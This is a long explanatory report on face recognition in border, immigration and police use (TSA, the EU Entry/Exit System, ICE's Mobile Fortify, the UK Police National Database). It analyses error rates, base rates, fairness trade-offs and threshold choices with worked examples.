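In May 2025 the staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a US federal watchdog, published a report on TSA's use of face recognition at security checkpoints. The campaign group EPIC summarised it in *PCLOB Staff Report Recommends TSA's Facial Recognition Program Remain Voluntary* (2025). The staff found that DHS's chief privacy officer had not carried out the privacy compliance review that the department's Directive 026-11 required. TSA had not disclosed a schedule for such reviews or committed to telling oversight bodies the results.

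DHS tested the accuracy of its systems under the directive it issued in September 2023. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS removes directive on face-recognition and face-capture technologies from website* (2025), DHS removed the directive from its website about three weeks after President Trump's inauguration in January 2025. The oversight staff recommended that DHS state whether the directive still applied. If the directive no longer applies, DHS may not have to repeat the tests on new versions of the software or with more volunteers.

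Much of the outside criticism of the airport programme concerns consent and how travellers are treated, and does not dispute the error rates. The Algorithmic Justice League (AJL), founded by Joy Buolamwini, collected 420 scorecards from travellers at 91 US airports between March 2024 and June 2025. According to the University of Oxford's *Dr Joy Buolamwini and AJL Release Report on TSA’s Facial Recognition Technology*, 99% of these travellers received no spoken notice that they could opt out. Of those who did opt out, 67% reported verbal abuse, public shaming or what they perceived as extra scrutiny. Travellers chose whether to submit a scorecard, and those with bad experiences were probably more likely to do so, so the percentages don't represent passengers in general.

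Still, the survey weakens one part of the agency's argument. DHS treats a missed match as minor because a person then does the check instead. But if staff sometimes treat people outside the automated process badly, a group with more misses may face worse than a few seconds' delay. The scorecards describe people who refused the scan, though, and staff may be more patient with someone the camera failed to recognise.

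### Why border logs do not show accepted impostors

When a gate rejects an honest traveller, an officer checks the passport, so the agency can count the error. But the gate logs an accepted impostor as a successful match, just as it would an honest traveller, and the officer has no reason to check the passport.

Let b be the share of travellers who are impostors. The share whom the gate rejects is

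(1 − b) × FNMR + b × (1 − FMR).

Suppose a million travellers use the gates, 100 of them are impostors, the FNMR is 1% and the FMR is 0.05%. The gates reject about 9,999 honest travellers and almost all of the impostors, about 10,099 people in total. Raising the FMR tenfold, to 0.5%, would reduce the expected number of rejections by less than one, while doubling the FNMR would increase that number by about 10,000.

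An agency that records the sex, age and nationality of its travellers can use its logs to compare misses between groups, as long as it allows for passengers whom staff divert to a manual check. It can't compare false matches this way, because two groups could differ tenfold in false match rate and still have practically identical logs. The absence of known impostors in a group is no evidence that its false match rate is low.

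A boarding gate exposes some false matches that a passport gate would not. If the system mistakes one passenger for another on the same flight, the other passenger will seem to board twice when they reach the gate. Grother and colleagues suggest counting such cases in the logs, and visitors in 2019 found some. They also saw cameras accidentally photograph airline staff near the gate and match them to passengers. The airline's head count may reveal that someone has boarded the wrong flight.

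When someone boards in place of a visa holder who wants to overstay, the switch leaves no trace. The visa holder never comes to the gate, so nobody boards twice, the head count is correct, and the border agency's records show that the visa holder has left the country.

A random stranger would rarely pass the face check in a passenger's place. In the simulation, a stranger had a 1 in 3,333 chance of matching anyone on a flight of 420 people. A stand-in has to match one particular passenger, and the chance of that is about 1 in 1.4 million if the comparisons are independent. A stand-in chosen for a close resemblance would do better, and one in a realistic mask better still. Grother and colleagues point out that a stand-in could get around the system more easily by failing the face check, appealing to the airline staff and boarding after a quick look at the passport.

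### Measuring false matches without waiting for impostors

Rechecking a random sample of accepted travellers would not help. With the figures above, the gates accept one impostor for every 20 million travellers. Officers would have to re-examine about that many people to encounter one, and they might accept that person too.

Sampling photographs works much better, because an agency can create as many non-mated searches as it likes. Grother and colleagues propose taking the photographs from a departed flight and searching for them in another flight's database. With 100 flights of 420 people, searching each flight's passengers against the other 99 databases gives about 4.2 million searches. At an FPIR of 0.03%, about 1,250 of them would return a false match, enough to compare women with men or one large region with another. The same faces recur in many searches, so the result is less precise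 than it would be with 1,250 independent events. The agency would also have to remove anyone who took two of the flights, since a correct match would otherwise be counted as an error.

Testing during live travel uses the agency's own cameras, software and passengers. Its main obstacle is privacy policy. DHS's rules require it to delete face images of US citizens within 12 hours, Biometric Update reports, while it often keeps those of non-citizens for up to 14 days. A nightly test could include both groups, but a weekly test would mostly measure non-citizens, whose error rates may differ from those of citizens. At TSA's checkpoints, the system normally deletes the photograph after a match, but officials told Nextgov that TSA can change the settings to log data for testing and that it does limited field tests.

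In a staged test, people working for the agency present someone else's passport at a real gate. This tests things that photographs can't, such as whether the officer is paying attention and whether the mask-detection software works. But it measures a low FMR poorly. If a gate's true FMR is 0.05%, there is a 61% chance that 1,000 staged attempts produce no false matches. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.05%, testers would need about 6,000 attempts with no false matches for each group they wanted to compare.

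Staged attempts are more useful for testing lookalikes and disguises, which should succeed more often. Grother and colleagues recommend live attempts to find out whether such an attack can succeed, and laboratory trials on identical equipment to measure how often it does. They also warn that mask detection software often increases misses, because it sometimes flags honest travellers. An agency that adds this software should therefore check whether it flags some groups more than others.

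### The EU Entry/Exit System

The Entry/Exit System gives the EU many live face comparisons. As late as November 2023, eu-LISA, the agency that runs the EU's large border databases, had no systems that used face recognition, according to slides by Blanco (2023). The systems then in operation had no explicit image quality requirements, so quality depended entirely on the member states.

The European Commission requires one-to-one face checks to have an FNMR below 1% at an FMR of 0.05%. For searches of the whole register at an FPIR of 0.1%, the miss rate must be below 1.5% for fingerprints alone and below 1% for fingerprints and face together. The Commission sets no limit for searches by face alone. Adding fingerprints should reduce the effect of face algorithms' large demographic differences in false matches, but it may add a difference by age, because fingerprint systems miss very young and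 elderly people more often.

These limits all apply to averages over everyone the system checks. If the FNMR is 2% for a tenth of travellers and 0.6% for the rest, the overall FNMR is 0.74% and the system passes. It would fail if the EU applied its limit to each group. DHS measured a 2% miss rate for Black volunteers at the security checkpoint, but the comparison is only rough, because the EU limit applies at a stated FMR and the published DHS results do not give one. An average can also conceal differences in FMR. If 5% of non-mated comparisons have an FMR of 0.5% and the rest have one of 0.025%, the overall FMR is just under 0.05%, despite the twentyfold difference.

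eu-LISA takes its regular measurements on a representative sample of live cases from selected border crossing points. The monitoring rules do not name any groups that the sample has to represent. A sample could reflect the overall number of travellers at each crossing and still contain very few people over 65 from West Africa, for whom NIST's results suggest that false matches may be especially common. Delays by some countries in introducing full checks could skew it further. A monthly FMR or FNMR for the whole system therefore shows whether it meets the legal limit, but any differential would only appear if eu-LISA also calculated the rates by group.

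The existing procedure would need little change. The system compares each new picture with those of people drawn at random, and it could instead draw them from people of the same sex, age group and nationality, all of which are in the passport. At an FMR of 0.05%, comparing each of 1,000 travellers with 200 others from the same group would produce about 100 false matches. That is enough to estimate the group's rate to within roughly 20%, or somewhat less precisely if a few faces cause many of the matches. The rules forbid personal information in the results, but a rate calculated from 1,000 people identifies none of them. Measuring differences by ethnic origin would be harder, because passports do not record it and EU law treats it as sensitive data.

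## Border face search used on the street: how base rates change what a match means

Almost everyone photographed at an airport gate already has a photograph in the database, because the agency builds the database from travel records and knows who is due to fly. On a street, some people aren't in the database. US immigration agents now photograph people on the street with a phone app, Mobile Fortify, which sends the pictures to the matching systems the government uses for travellers. Even if those systems made errors at the same rates in both places, a match on the street would be less likely to be correct.

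### The app and its databases

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports people inside the United States, put the Mobile Fortify app into operation on 20 May 2025, according to DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory*. An agent photographs a face, fingertips or an identity document. The app sends the data to Customs and Border Protection (CBP), whose systems compare it with existing records and return possible matches with biographical details. CBP uses technology from NEC, and ICE has no contract of its own with NEC for the app. Biometric Update's *ICE facial recognition app Mobile Fortify powered by NEC* reports that the same CBP systems check travellers at airports and border crossings.

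The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people* summarises a DHS privacy analysis of the app. CBP's Traveler Verification Service searches for the face first. If it finds no match, the agent can photograph the person's fingertips and search IDENT, the government's largest biometric database. Agents may collect photographs regardless of a person's citizenship, and ICE gives people no opportunity to decline. DHS keeps the photographs for 15 years, including those that match nobody. Agents had used the app 100,000 times by February 2026, according to a WIRED report that the project also summarises.

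The databases behind the app hold more than 1.2 billion face images, according to Bloomberg News' *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026). This is the number of images, not people, and a single search may not cover all of them.

### Tests of the algorithm and of the app

An NEC algorithm was one of the few search algorithms in NIST's 2019 study that largely avoided demographic differences in false positives. Biometric Update's *ICE’s facial recognition app is new* cites a 2023 test of NEC's software by the UK's National Physical Laboratory. With 10,000 people in the database, one search in 6,000 gave a false match, and the laboratory found no statistically significant race or gender bias at the thresholds it specified. Critics dispute that finding because error rates differed by skin tone at looser thresholds.

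These results don't cover the app. According to the DHS inventory, ICE did not train, test or evaluate the models. The inventory lists the app as deployed, but its pre-deployment testing, impact assessment and appeal process as still in progress. In their *Mobile Fortify fact sheet*, House Homeland Security Committee Democrats also object that agents received the app while it was still in beta testing. The inventory entry gives no threshold, false positive identification rate (FPIR) or true positive identification rate (TPIR).

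The size of the database is enough to prevent the British figure from carrying over. Suppose CBP used the same threshold to search 100 million people, and the algorithm compared the probe with each of them separately. The chance of a false match for someone who isn't in the database would be

1 − (1 − 1/6,000)^10,000 ≈ 81%.

CBP can avoid this by setting a stricter threshold, though the search would then miss more true matches. NEC's search also may not make its comparisons separately. But nobody can work out the app's false positive identification rate (FPIR) from the published tests.

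The database is only one of the differences between an airport check and a street scan.

| | Boarding gate | Street scan |
|---|---|---|
| Image | Fixed camera; the passenger stops and faces it | An agent's phone, in any light, sometimes against resistance |
| People | Passengers booked on the flight | Anyone an agent decides to photograph |
| Database | 420 people in NIST's simulation | Part or all of a collection of 1.2 billion images |
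| If the face search finds nobody | Staff check the passport | The agent can search by fingerprint |

### The share of matches that are correct

Let π be the share of people searched who are in the database, T the TPIR and F the FPIR. Out of N searches, πN are for people in the database, and πTN of these return the right person. The other (1 − π)N searches are for people who aren't in it, and (1 − π)FN of these return a stranger. The share of matches that are correct is therefore

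πT ÷ [πT + (1 − π)F].

Suppose T is 95% for everyone, while F is 0.4% for one group and 4% for another. The table shows what happens when agents scan 100,000 people from each group.

| Share in the database | Correct matches, either group | Wrong matches, F = 0.4% | Wrong matches, F = 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 93,100 | 8 (0.009% of matches) | 80 (0.09%) |
| 30% | 28,500 | 280 (1.0%) | 2,800 (8.9%) |
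| 10% | 9,500 | 360 (3.7%) | 3,600 (27%) |

If 98% of the people searched are in the gallery, which is plausible for an airport, fewer than one match in 1,000 is wrong, even in the group with the higher false positive identification rate (FPIR). If only 30% are in the gallery, about one match in 11 is wrong in that group, with the same algorithm and threshold.

It is easier to see what causes the change if we write the formula as odds, the number of correct matches for each wrong one:

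odds that a match is correct = [π ÷ (1 − π)] × [T ÷ F].

The choice of people to scan determines the first factor, and the algorithm and the images determine the second. Lowering the share of scanned people who are in the database from 98% to 30% cuts the odds that a match is correct by a factor of 114, while the tenfold demographic differential cuts them by a factor of 10. In this example, an agency that moved its airport system to the street would lose more reliability from the change in who is scanned than from the difference between groups. Bad photographs would matter less. If they reduced T from 95% to 70%, with 30% of people in the database and F at 4%, the share of matches that are wrong would rise from 8.9% to about 12%.

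The formula assumes that a search for someone in the database returns either the right person or nobody, but such a search can also return a stranger. If the 5% of these searches that miss the right person return a stranger at the rate F, the share of airport matches that are wrong rises from 0.09% to about 0.3% for the worse-affected group. The street figures hardly change, because most wrong matches there involve people who aren't in the database.

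The true π for Mobile Fortify is unknown, but DHS could estimate it from its own logs. If M is the share of scans that return a match, then

π = (M − F) ÷ (T − F).

If the search returned a match for 95% of scanned people who were in the database and 4% of those who were not, a match in 31.3% of scans would mean that 30% of the people scanned were in the database. To make this estimate, DHS would first need to measure both rates on photographs from agents' phones, separately for each group.

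### Two names for one woman

The best-documented misidentification happened during an immigration raid in Oregon in 2025. An officer photographed a detained woman, identified in court papers as M-J-M-A-, and searched for her face with Mobile Fortify. Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight*, citing the judge's opinion, reports that the search returned a "similar person" and that the officer was not sure it was her. A second photo returned someone else. Both names were wrong, according to 404 Media's *ICE’s Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice*, which draws on a CBP official's testimony about the scans.

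The words "similar person" suggest that the app may show the closest faces it finds even when their scores are low. But it doesn't always return someone. In footage described in Truthout's *Newly Released Footage Highlights ICE’s Use of Facial Recognition Technology*, an agent in Oregon says "Mobile Fortify couldn't find him" after another agent appears to scan a farm worker's face. The app therefore probably applies a score threshold, though perhaps a loose one. If it had no threshold and 30% of the people scanned were in the database, at least 70% of results would be wrong.

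One documented case among 100,000 uses provides almost no information about the error rate. The scans of M-J-M-A- became known because she sued, and most people the app misidentifies cannot find out what it displayed.

The case does count against ICE's account of what a match means. According to 404 Media, ICE has told lawmakers that the app gives a "definitive" determination of immigration status and that agents should trust it over a birth certificate. The DHS inventory describes the results only as "possible matches", and the judge in Oregon concluded that nothing less than fingerprinting would provide certainty. Yet in the procedure that the privacy analysis describes, agents take fingerprints when the face search finds no match, so a wrong match would not trigger that check.

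The comparison with birth certificates is especially weak for people born in the United States who have never had a passport. They are the most likely to rely on a birth certificate, and less likely than travellers or immigrants to be in DHS's databases. If someone is not in the databases, any match for them is wrong, however accurate the algorithm is for everybody else.

EPIC's *Coalition Letter on ICE Mobile Fortify* (2025) argues that treating a match as definitive conflicts with the last known DHS policy, which prohibited agents from using face recognition as the sole basis for enforcement. A federal judge in Kentucky has since applied a similar principle to an ordinary police case. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that police jailed a man for cheque fraud after a face match, although he could show that he had not been at the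 bank. The judge let his suit proceed and wrote that the constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI".

Independent corroboration multiplies the odds that a match is correct. In the street example, with F at 4%, those odds are about 10 to 1. If people pass a second check 50 times as often when the match is correct as when it is wrong, passing it would raise the odds to about 500 to 1. A glance at the two photographs would add less, because a false match usually looks plausible.

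### Why equal error rates do not make matches equally trustworthy

Even if the two groups had the same false positive rate, their matches would not be equally reliable if the share of scanned people who are in the database differed. Suppose T is 95% and F is 0.4% in both groups, but 60% of the people scanned from group A are in the database and only 20% of those from group B. About 0.3% of matches are then wrong in group A and 1.7% in group B.

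Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved that this conflict is general. Her example was COMPAS, a program that rates how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had found that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high-risk. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Both claims were right about the data. In that data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended.

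Her proof rearranges the formula for trust in a match. If V is the share of matches that are correct, then

F = [π ÷ (1 − π)] × [(1 − V) ÷ V] × T.

If two groups have the same V and the same T but a different π, they must have a different F, unless the system produces no false positives, in which case V is 100% in every group. In the example, group B's F would have to fall to 0.067%, a sixth of group A's, for group B's matches to be as likely to be correct as group A's.

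Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, reached a related result for systems that give each person a probability instead of a yes or no. They set three conditions:

- Among people given a probability of, say, 70%, about 70% really are positive cases, in each group separately.
- People who are positive cases receive the same average score in both groups.
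- People who are not positive cases receive the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold together only if prediction is perfect or the two groups have equal base rates. To see why, let p be a group's base rate, y the average score of its positive cases and x the average score of the others. The first condition makes the group's average score equal to its base rate, so

(1 − p)x + py = p, which gives (1 − p)x = p(1 − y).

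If two groups have the same x and y but different base rates p, the equation can hold for both only when x is 0 and y is 1, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that if a system comes close to meeting all three conditions, either its predictions are close to perfect or the groups have nearly equal base rates.

The approximate version matters for face recognition, which is much closer to perfect prediction than COMPAS is. With F at 4% in both groups, 2.7% of group A's matches and 14.4% of group B's would be wrong, a gap of 11.7 percentage points. With F at 0.4%, the unavoidable gap is less than 1.5 points. Reducing false positives for everybody therefore narrows the conflict but can't remove it.

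### Which equality to test

An agency can't ask a supplier to guarantee equally trustworthy matches, because trust depends on π, which changes with the neighbourhood and the agents' habits. A supplier can show that F and T are similar across groups on a stated database, with photographs like those the agents will take. The agency then has to calculate V for each place where it plans to use the system.

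Making matches equally reliable in both groups would also be the wrong goal for a street search. In the example, loosening group A's threshold until its F reached about 2.4%, six times group B's, would achieve this if T stayed the same. But a person from group A who isn't in the database would then be six times as likely to be falsely matched as a person from group B who isn't in it. That person doesn't benefit from many others in group A being in the database.

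Chouldechova's analysis of penalties supports testing F. If a positive result leads to a harsher penalty, the difference in average penalty between innocent people in two groups equals the extra penalty multiplied by the difference in their false positive rates. If agents detained everyone who matched, an F of 0.4% would mean 4 wrongful detentions for every 1,000 people scanned who are not in the database, and an F of 4% would mean 40. Some false matches do less harm than this, because the matched record may belong to a citizen. But F is the closest measure of the risk the algorithm creates for someone it should not match.

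T also matters because an immigration agent may use a match to confirm that somebody is in the country lawfully, whereas on a watchlist a miss usually benefits the person scanned. In Minnesota, agents handcuffed Julio Cesar Martinez Garcia, a US citizen, told him that his identity papers were fake or proved nothing, and drove him around for about half an hour. They released him after another agent's face scan showed that he was a citizen, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2026). People in a group with a lower T would be released this way less often.

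His case also shows that identity and immigration status are separate questions. One of the agents who first stopped him had already scanned his face and told him he was born in Mexico City. Even if that was correct, he was still a citizen.

### Whom agents choose to scan

The number of wrong matches in a group depends on how often agents scan its members as well as on the algorithm. If s is the average number of scans per member of the group, then

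wrong matches per member ≈ s × (1 − π) × F.

Suppose agents scan members of one group ten times as often as members of another, and π and F are the same for both groups. The first group has ten times as many wrong matches per member, although a test of the algorithm would show no differential. If F is also ten times as high for the first group, that group has a hundred times as many wrong matches per member.

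In December 2025, DHS began sending extra officers to Minnesota, and more than 3,000 took part at the operation's peak. The judge found that agents had stopped many of the people who gave evidence, including several US citizens, solely because of their race or ethnicity. At a Target store, agents tackled and arrested a Hispanic citizen but questioned none of the white bystanders who were also shouting at them. In several of the encounters, agents photographed or scanned people's faces.

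This evidence comes from a few dozen encounters that the plaintiffs selected, and the government did not dispute most of it. The judge concluded that the agencies likely maintained unconstitutional policies but denied an injunction, partly because the operation had shrunk. The findings do not bind a later trial. The encounters are good evidence that agents chose some people by ethnicity, but they can't show how often agents scanned members of any group.

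Selecting people by ethnicity can even make matches look more reliable. About 76,000 people of Somali descent live in Minnesota, of whom about 32,000 are naturalised citizens and 4,000 are not citizens. These 36,000 people, 47% of the total, have dealt with the immigration authorities and are probably in the databases. People born in the United States who hold passports probably are too. If agents concentrate on groups with many immigrants, π rises and so does the share of correct matches. But around 94% of Somalis in Minnesota are US citizens, so agents who scanned them at random would mostly be checking citizens, whether or not the search returned a correct match. An agency could therefore report a high V while its agents were stopping people because of their ethnicity.

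Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed (2026), in *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push*, distinguish unequal accuracy from unequal exposure to scanning and argue that Black migrants suffer from both. Their case is stronger on exposure. For unequal accuracy, they cite Buolamwini and Gebru's 2018 study, which tested programs that guess a person's gender. They also describe racial bias as built into face recognition. NEC's results in NIST's test count against that claim, although they don't show that Mobile Fortify is free of such bias.

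The two problems can also occur together. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* describes how the pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to look for shoplifters, mainly in non-white neighbourhoods. Federal regulators noted higher false positive rates in stores that served mostly Black and Asian communities. A better algorithm could have reduced those rates, but customers in these neighbourhoods would still have been scanned more often than customers elsewhere.

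Both s and π may soon change again. *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026) reported in June that ICE planned to give a face recognition app to potentially more than a thousand local agencies. *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (Anderson, 2026) also described the plan. If local police scanned people during ordinary traffic stops, they would probably meet more people who were born in the United States and have no passport. That would lower π and make each match less trustworthy. The House Democrats' bill would instead restrict such apps to ports of entry, where almost everyone is likely to be in the database.

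## The UK Police National Database: choosing a threshold

Mobile Fortify's threshold and error rates are both secret. British police also keep the threshold of their national face search secret, but the search's error rates at five possible thresholds are public. In 2024 police raised the threshold to reduce bias, then lowered it a month later because they were getting too few leads.

### How police search the database

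The Police National Database (PND) holds records from all 43 police forces in England and Wales, Police Scotland, the Northern Irish police and several specialist forces. It includes about 19 million custody images, the photographs police take of people they detain. Police make around 25,000 face searches of these images a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of a test of the system. The probe usually comes from a security camera, a phone, a doorbell camera or social media. An algorithm from the company Cognitec returns a list of candidates. A trained operator compares them with the probe by eye and passes any match to an investigating officer, who has to find other evidence before acting on it.

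A wrong candidate is someone in the database who looks like the person in the probe and may become a suspect in a stranger's crime. The error doesn't harm the person in the probe, whom police still haven't identified. Some of these candidates shouldn't be in the database, because police have kept custody images they had no right to keep. Computer Weekly reports two official estimates of how many: "hundreds of thousands" and "probably several million".

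### The volunteers and their photographs

The Home Office commissioned the test in the winter of 2023, and the results came out on 4 December 2025 in the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) report *Facial Recognition Technologies*. NPL used photographs of 401 volunteers aged 12 to 76. Most were actors and extras, and the under-18s were police cadets. The volunteers included 98 Asian, 111 Black and 168 white people. "Asian" here mainly means people of Indian, Pakistani or Bangladeshi origin. The Metropolitan Police had collected the photographs in 2022 for a test of NEC's software, and NPL has since used them to test live video systems too.

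The set has 3,914 photographs of four kinds: custody-style portraits, pictures from the kind of phone officers carry, pictures from an ordinary digital camera, and selfies. NPL put one portrait of each volunteer into a database with about 180,000 real custody images, roughly 30,000 for each sex in each of the three ethnic groups. It used the other 3,513 photographs as probes for mated searches. For non-mated searches, it used all 3,914 and left the volunteer's own portrait out of the database.

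With no threshold, the algorithm put the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 mated searches, but this result doesn't measure false positives.

### What each threshold does

| Threshold | FPIR, white | FPIR, Asian | FPIR, Black | TPIR, white | TPIR, Asian | TPIR, Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 99.7% | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| 0.75 | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 99.1% | 100.0% | 99.5% |
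| 0.80 | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 98.7% | 99.4% | 99.2% |
| 0.85 | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 96.9% | 99.2% | 96.8% |
| 0.90 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 91.3% | 97.9% | 86.9% |

Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 moves the inequality from false positives to misses. At 0.80 the three groups have very unequal false positive rates but similar miss rates, between 0.6% and 1.3%, with the highest for white people. At 0.90 there are no false positives, but the algorithm misses 2.1% of Asian people, 8.7% of white people and 13.1% of Black people.

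The choice of threshold also changed which group fared worst. At 0.80, the high false positive rate for Black people came almost entirely from women, whose FPIR was 9.9%, against 0.4% for Black men. At 0.90, Black men had the highest miss rate, 17%, against about 10% for Black women. Asian people had many false positives at 0.80 and the fewest misses at 0.90, as happens when all of a group's scores are higher, like those of group C in the earlier invented example. The Black volunteers were more like group B, whose mated and non-mated scores were closer together.

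Age mattered as well. At 0.80 the FPIR was 5.2% for people aged 21 to 29 and 0.1% for those aged 42 and over.

At a threshold of 0.80, Black women's FPIR was almost 100 times white women's, a difference of about 10 percentage points. At 0.70, it was only about five times as high, but the difference had grown to about 57 percentage points.

The ratio of almost 100 is also imprecise. For white people, the FPIR and its standard error are both 0.04%, which happens when a single volunteer accounts for all the false positives. If that white woman had not taken part, the ratio would have been infinite. Among the 60 Black women, the standard error was 2.6 percentage points, so their true rate could plausibly be from about 5% to 15%. Even 5% is far above the rate for white women, so the gap is clearly large.

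### Who becomes a false candidate

These rates are grouped by who police search for, but the harm falls on the people the search returns. Most, but not all, false candidates belong to the same demographic group as the person in the probe. NPL therefore counted the false candidates directly and calculated how their demographic mix would change if police searched for a different mix of people.

Let wᵢ be the share of probes that come from group i, and cᵢⱼ the chance that a non-mated search for someone in group i returns someone from group j as the top candidate. Group j's share of the top false candidates is

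(the sum of wᵢ × cᵢⱼ over all i) ÷ (the sum of wᵢ × FPIRᵢ over all i).

The test supplies c and FPIR, but the weights can come from any source. NPL tried equal weights, the groups' proportions in the census for England and Wales, and their proportions among people arrested. These are the results at a threshold of 0.70.

| | Even mix | Census | Arrests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-mated searches that return someone | 34% | 15% | 13% |
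| Asian women among top candidates | 20% | 17% | 4% |
| Asian men | 19% | 15% | 27% |
| Black women | 37% | 15% | 9% |
| Black men | 12% | 5% | 16% |
| White women | 8% | 33% | 14% |
| White men | 4% | 16% | 29% |

Black women's share falls from 37% to 9% because police arrest few of them and so, presumably, search for few of them. NPL concludes that the mix of probes can affect equity more than bias in the algorithm does. This is true of the totals, and the 37% would be a badly wrong forecast for real police work.

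The algorithm's errors are still unequal after reweighting, however. Black women make up about 1% of the arrests NPL used and 9% of the resulting false candidates, so they are over-represented about ninefold. With an even mix, they were over-represented only about twofold, at 17% of the probes and 37% of the false candidates. Asian and Black people together make up about 18% of the arrests and 56% of the false candidates. For a given group, the risk in a single search is the same under all three mixes. At a threshold of 0.70, a search for a Black woman who isn't in the database returns a false candidate 72% of the time, compared with 8% for a white man.

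Some of the Black women returned as false candidates appear in searches for people who are not Black women. With the arrest mix, a Black woman is the top candidate in about 1.2 of every 100 non-mated searches (9% of 13%). Searches for Black women can account for at most about 0.7 of these (72% of 1%), so roughly a third or more must come from searches for other people, perhaps mostly Black men.

A group's share of the false candidates can also rise while fewer of its members are falsely returned. With the arrest mix and no threshold, every search returned someone, and Black women were 4% of the top candidates, or 4 in every 100 non-mated searches. The threshold of 0.70 more than doubled their share but cut their number by about 70%.

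Arrests are an imperfect guide to the right weights. People who have been arrested will usually have a custody image in the database. The false positives in NPL's calculation come from searches for people who have no image there, and the demographic mix of those people may be different.

### A database a hundred times larger

The PND has about 105 times as many images as the test database. If the algorithm compared the probe with each image separately, the overall FPIR of 2.7% at 0.80 would grow to

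1 − (1 − 0.027)^105 ≈ 94%,

and the 0.2% at 0.85 would grow to about 19%. These figures are probably too high, since the same formula overestimated false positives in the watchlist experiment by Drozdowski and colleagues, and Cognitec's search may not work this way. But a threshold that keeps false positives rare among 180,000 images can't be relied on to do so among 19 million.

The demographic mix of the database also matters, but NPL's reweighting changed only the probes. If the PND's images had the same mix as the arrests, it would hold about 190,000 images of Black women, six times as many as the test database, and 13 million of white men, more than 400 times as many as the test database. White men would have far more chances of a false match than they had in the test, so their FPIR would rise by a much larger factor than Black women's. The gap between the groups could shrink a lot,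 and at a loose threshold it might almost vanish because nearly every search would return someone.

The test images had about 200 pixels between the eyes, and the photographers retook most pictures that were out of focus or blurred. Frames from security cameras are often much worse. The Home Office states that at the setting police use, the algorithm finds the right person in over 99% of searches if that person is in the database, but this result comes from good photographs of cooperative volunteers. Misses would probably be more common and less equal across demographic groups on blurred frames, as errors were in the experiments by Bhatta and colleagues. NPL cautions that police may have to adjust the threshold to the quality of their images.

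The threshold is secret, but police probably use about 0.80 or lower, because the 99% figure matches NPL's overall TPIR of 99.0% at 0.80, which fell to 97.4% at 0.85. At 0.80 or lower, at least one in ten non-mated searches for Black women in the test gave a false positive. That rate is hard to reconcile with the Home Office's statement that the algorithm favours wrong candidates from some groups "in a limited set of circumstances".

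### How police raised the threshold and lowered it again

The Home Office had some warning of demographic differences before NPL's test. Police forces had been able to search the PND by face for years when a new version of the algorithm arrived in 2021. Home Office tests in 2022 found that the new version returned seven times as many correct matches as the old one, but that women had more false positives than men and performance varied between racial groups.

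Wilding and Boffey reported the following events from internal police documents in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (December 2025). In September 2024, police chiefs learned from an NPL review that the system was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which coordinates the forces, then ordered a higher threshold. It reversed the order the following month, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that gave a potential match from 56% to 14%. At 25,000 searches a month, that is a fall from 14,000 searches with a potential match to 3,500.

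The documents acknowledge that the change greatly reduced bias by race, age and sex, but also state that it "had a significant negative impact on operational effectiveness". Whether that is true depends on how many of the lost matches were correct, which can't be worked out from the two percentages. If a potential match means that the software returned at least one candidate, the percentages are consistent with both of these invented cases.

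| | Good photographs | Poor photographs |
|---|---|---|
| People searched for who are in the database | 15% | 70% |
| TPIR, before and after | 99%, 92% | 70%, 20% |
| FPIR, before and after | 48%, 0% | 23%, 0% |
| Correct matches per 100 searches | 15, 14 | 49, 14 |
| Wrong matches per 100 searches | 41, 0 | 7, 0 |

In the first case, which uses NPL's TPIR at 0.80 and 0.90, almost all the leads police lost were wrong, so they had no good reason to return to the earlier threshold. In the second, they lost five correct matches for every wrong one, so their complaint was justified. The forces could find out which case is closer to the truth by rerunning old searches in which they later identified the person, using both thresholds.

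The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* provides some evidence for the first case. It reports 57 matches or leads from 3,813 PND searches by Police Scotland (1.5%). If Scottish searches returned candidates anywhere near as often as the 56% in the NPCC's figures, almost all of those candidates produced no match or lead. The evidence isn't strong, because Police Scotland may count leads differently or search with worse photographs.

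### The arguments over the decision

The main defence from police and the Home Office is that people check the results. Search results are treated as intelligence, not evidence, and two people look at every match. The Home Office says these safeguards were in place long before NPL's report. According to the NPCC's documents, no force had reported a wrongful arrest from a PND face search by November 2025. But nobody knows how many people police have questioned because of a wrong match, and a force that doesn't record why someone became a suspect may not notice its mistake.

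Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of face recognition, answered that "convenience is a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights". He also pointed out that wrong matches waste police time, which counts against the lower threshold by the forces' own standard of effectiveness.

The regulators objected mainly to the secrecy. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, had learned of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police. The ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) called this "disappointing". William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, said that oversight depends on such research being published promptly. The Association of Police and Crime Commissioners (APCC), which represents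 the elected officials who oversee police forces, spoke of "a concerning in-built bias".

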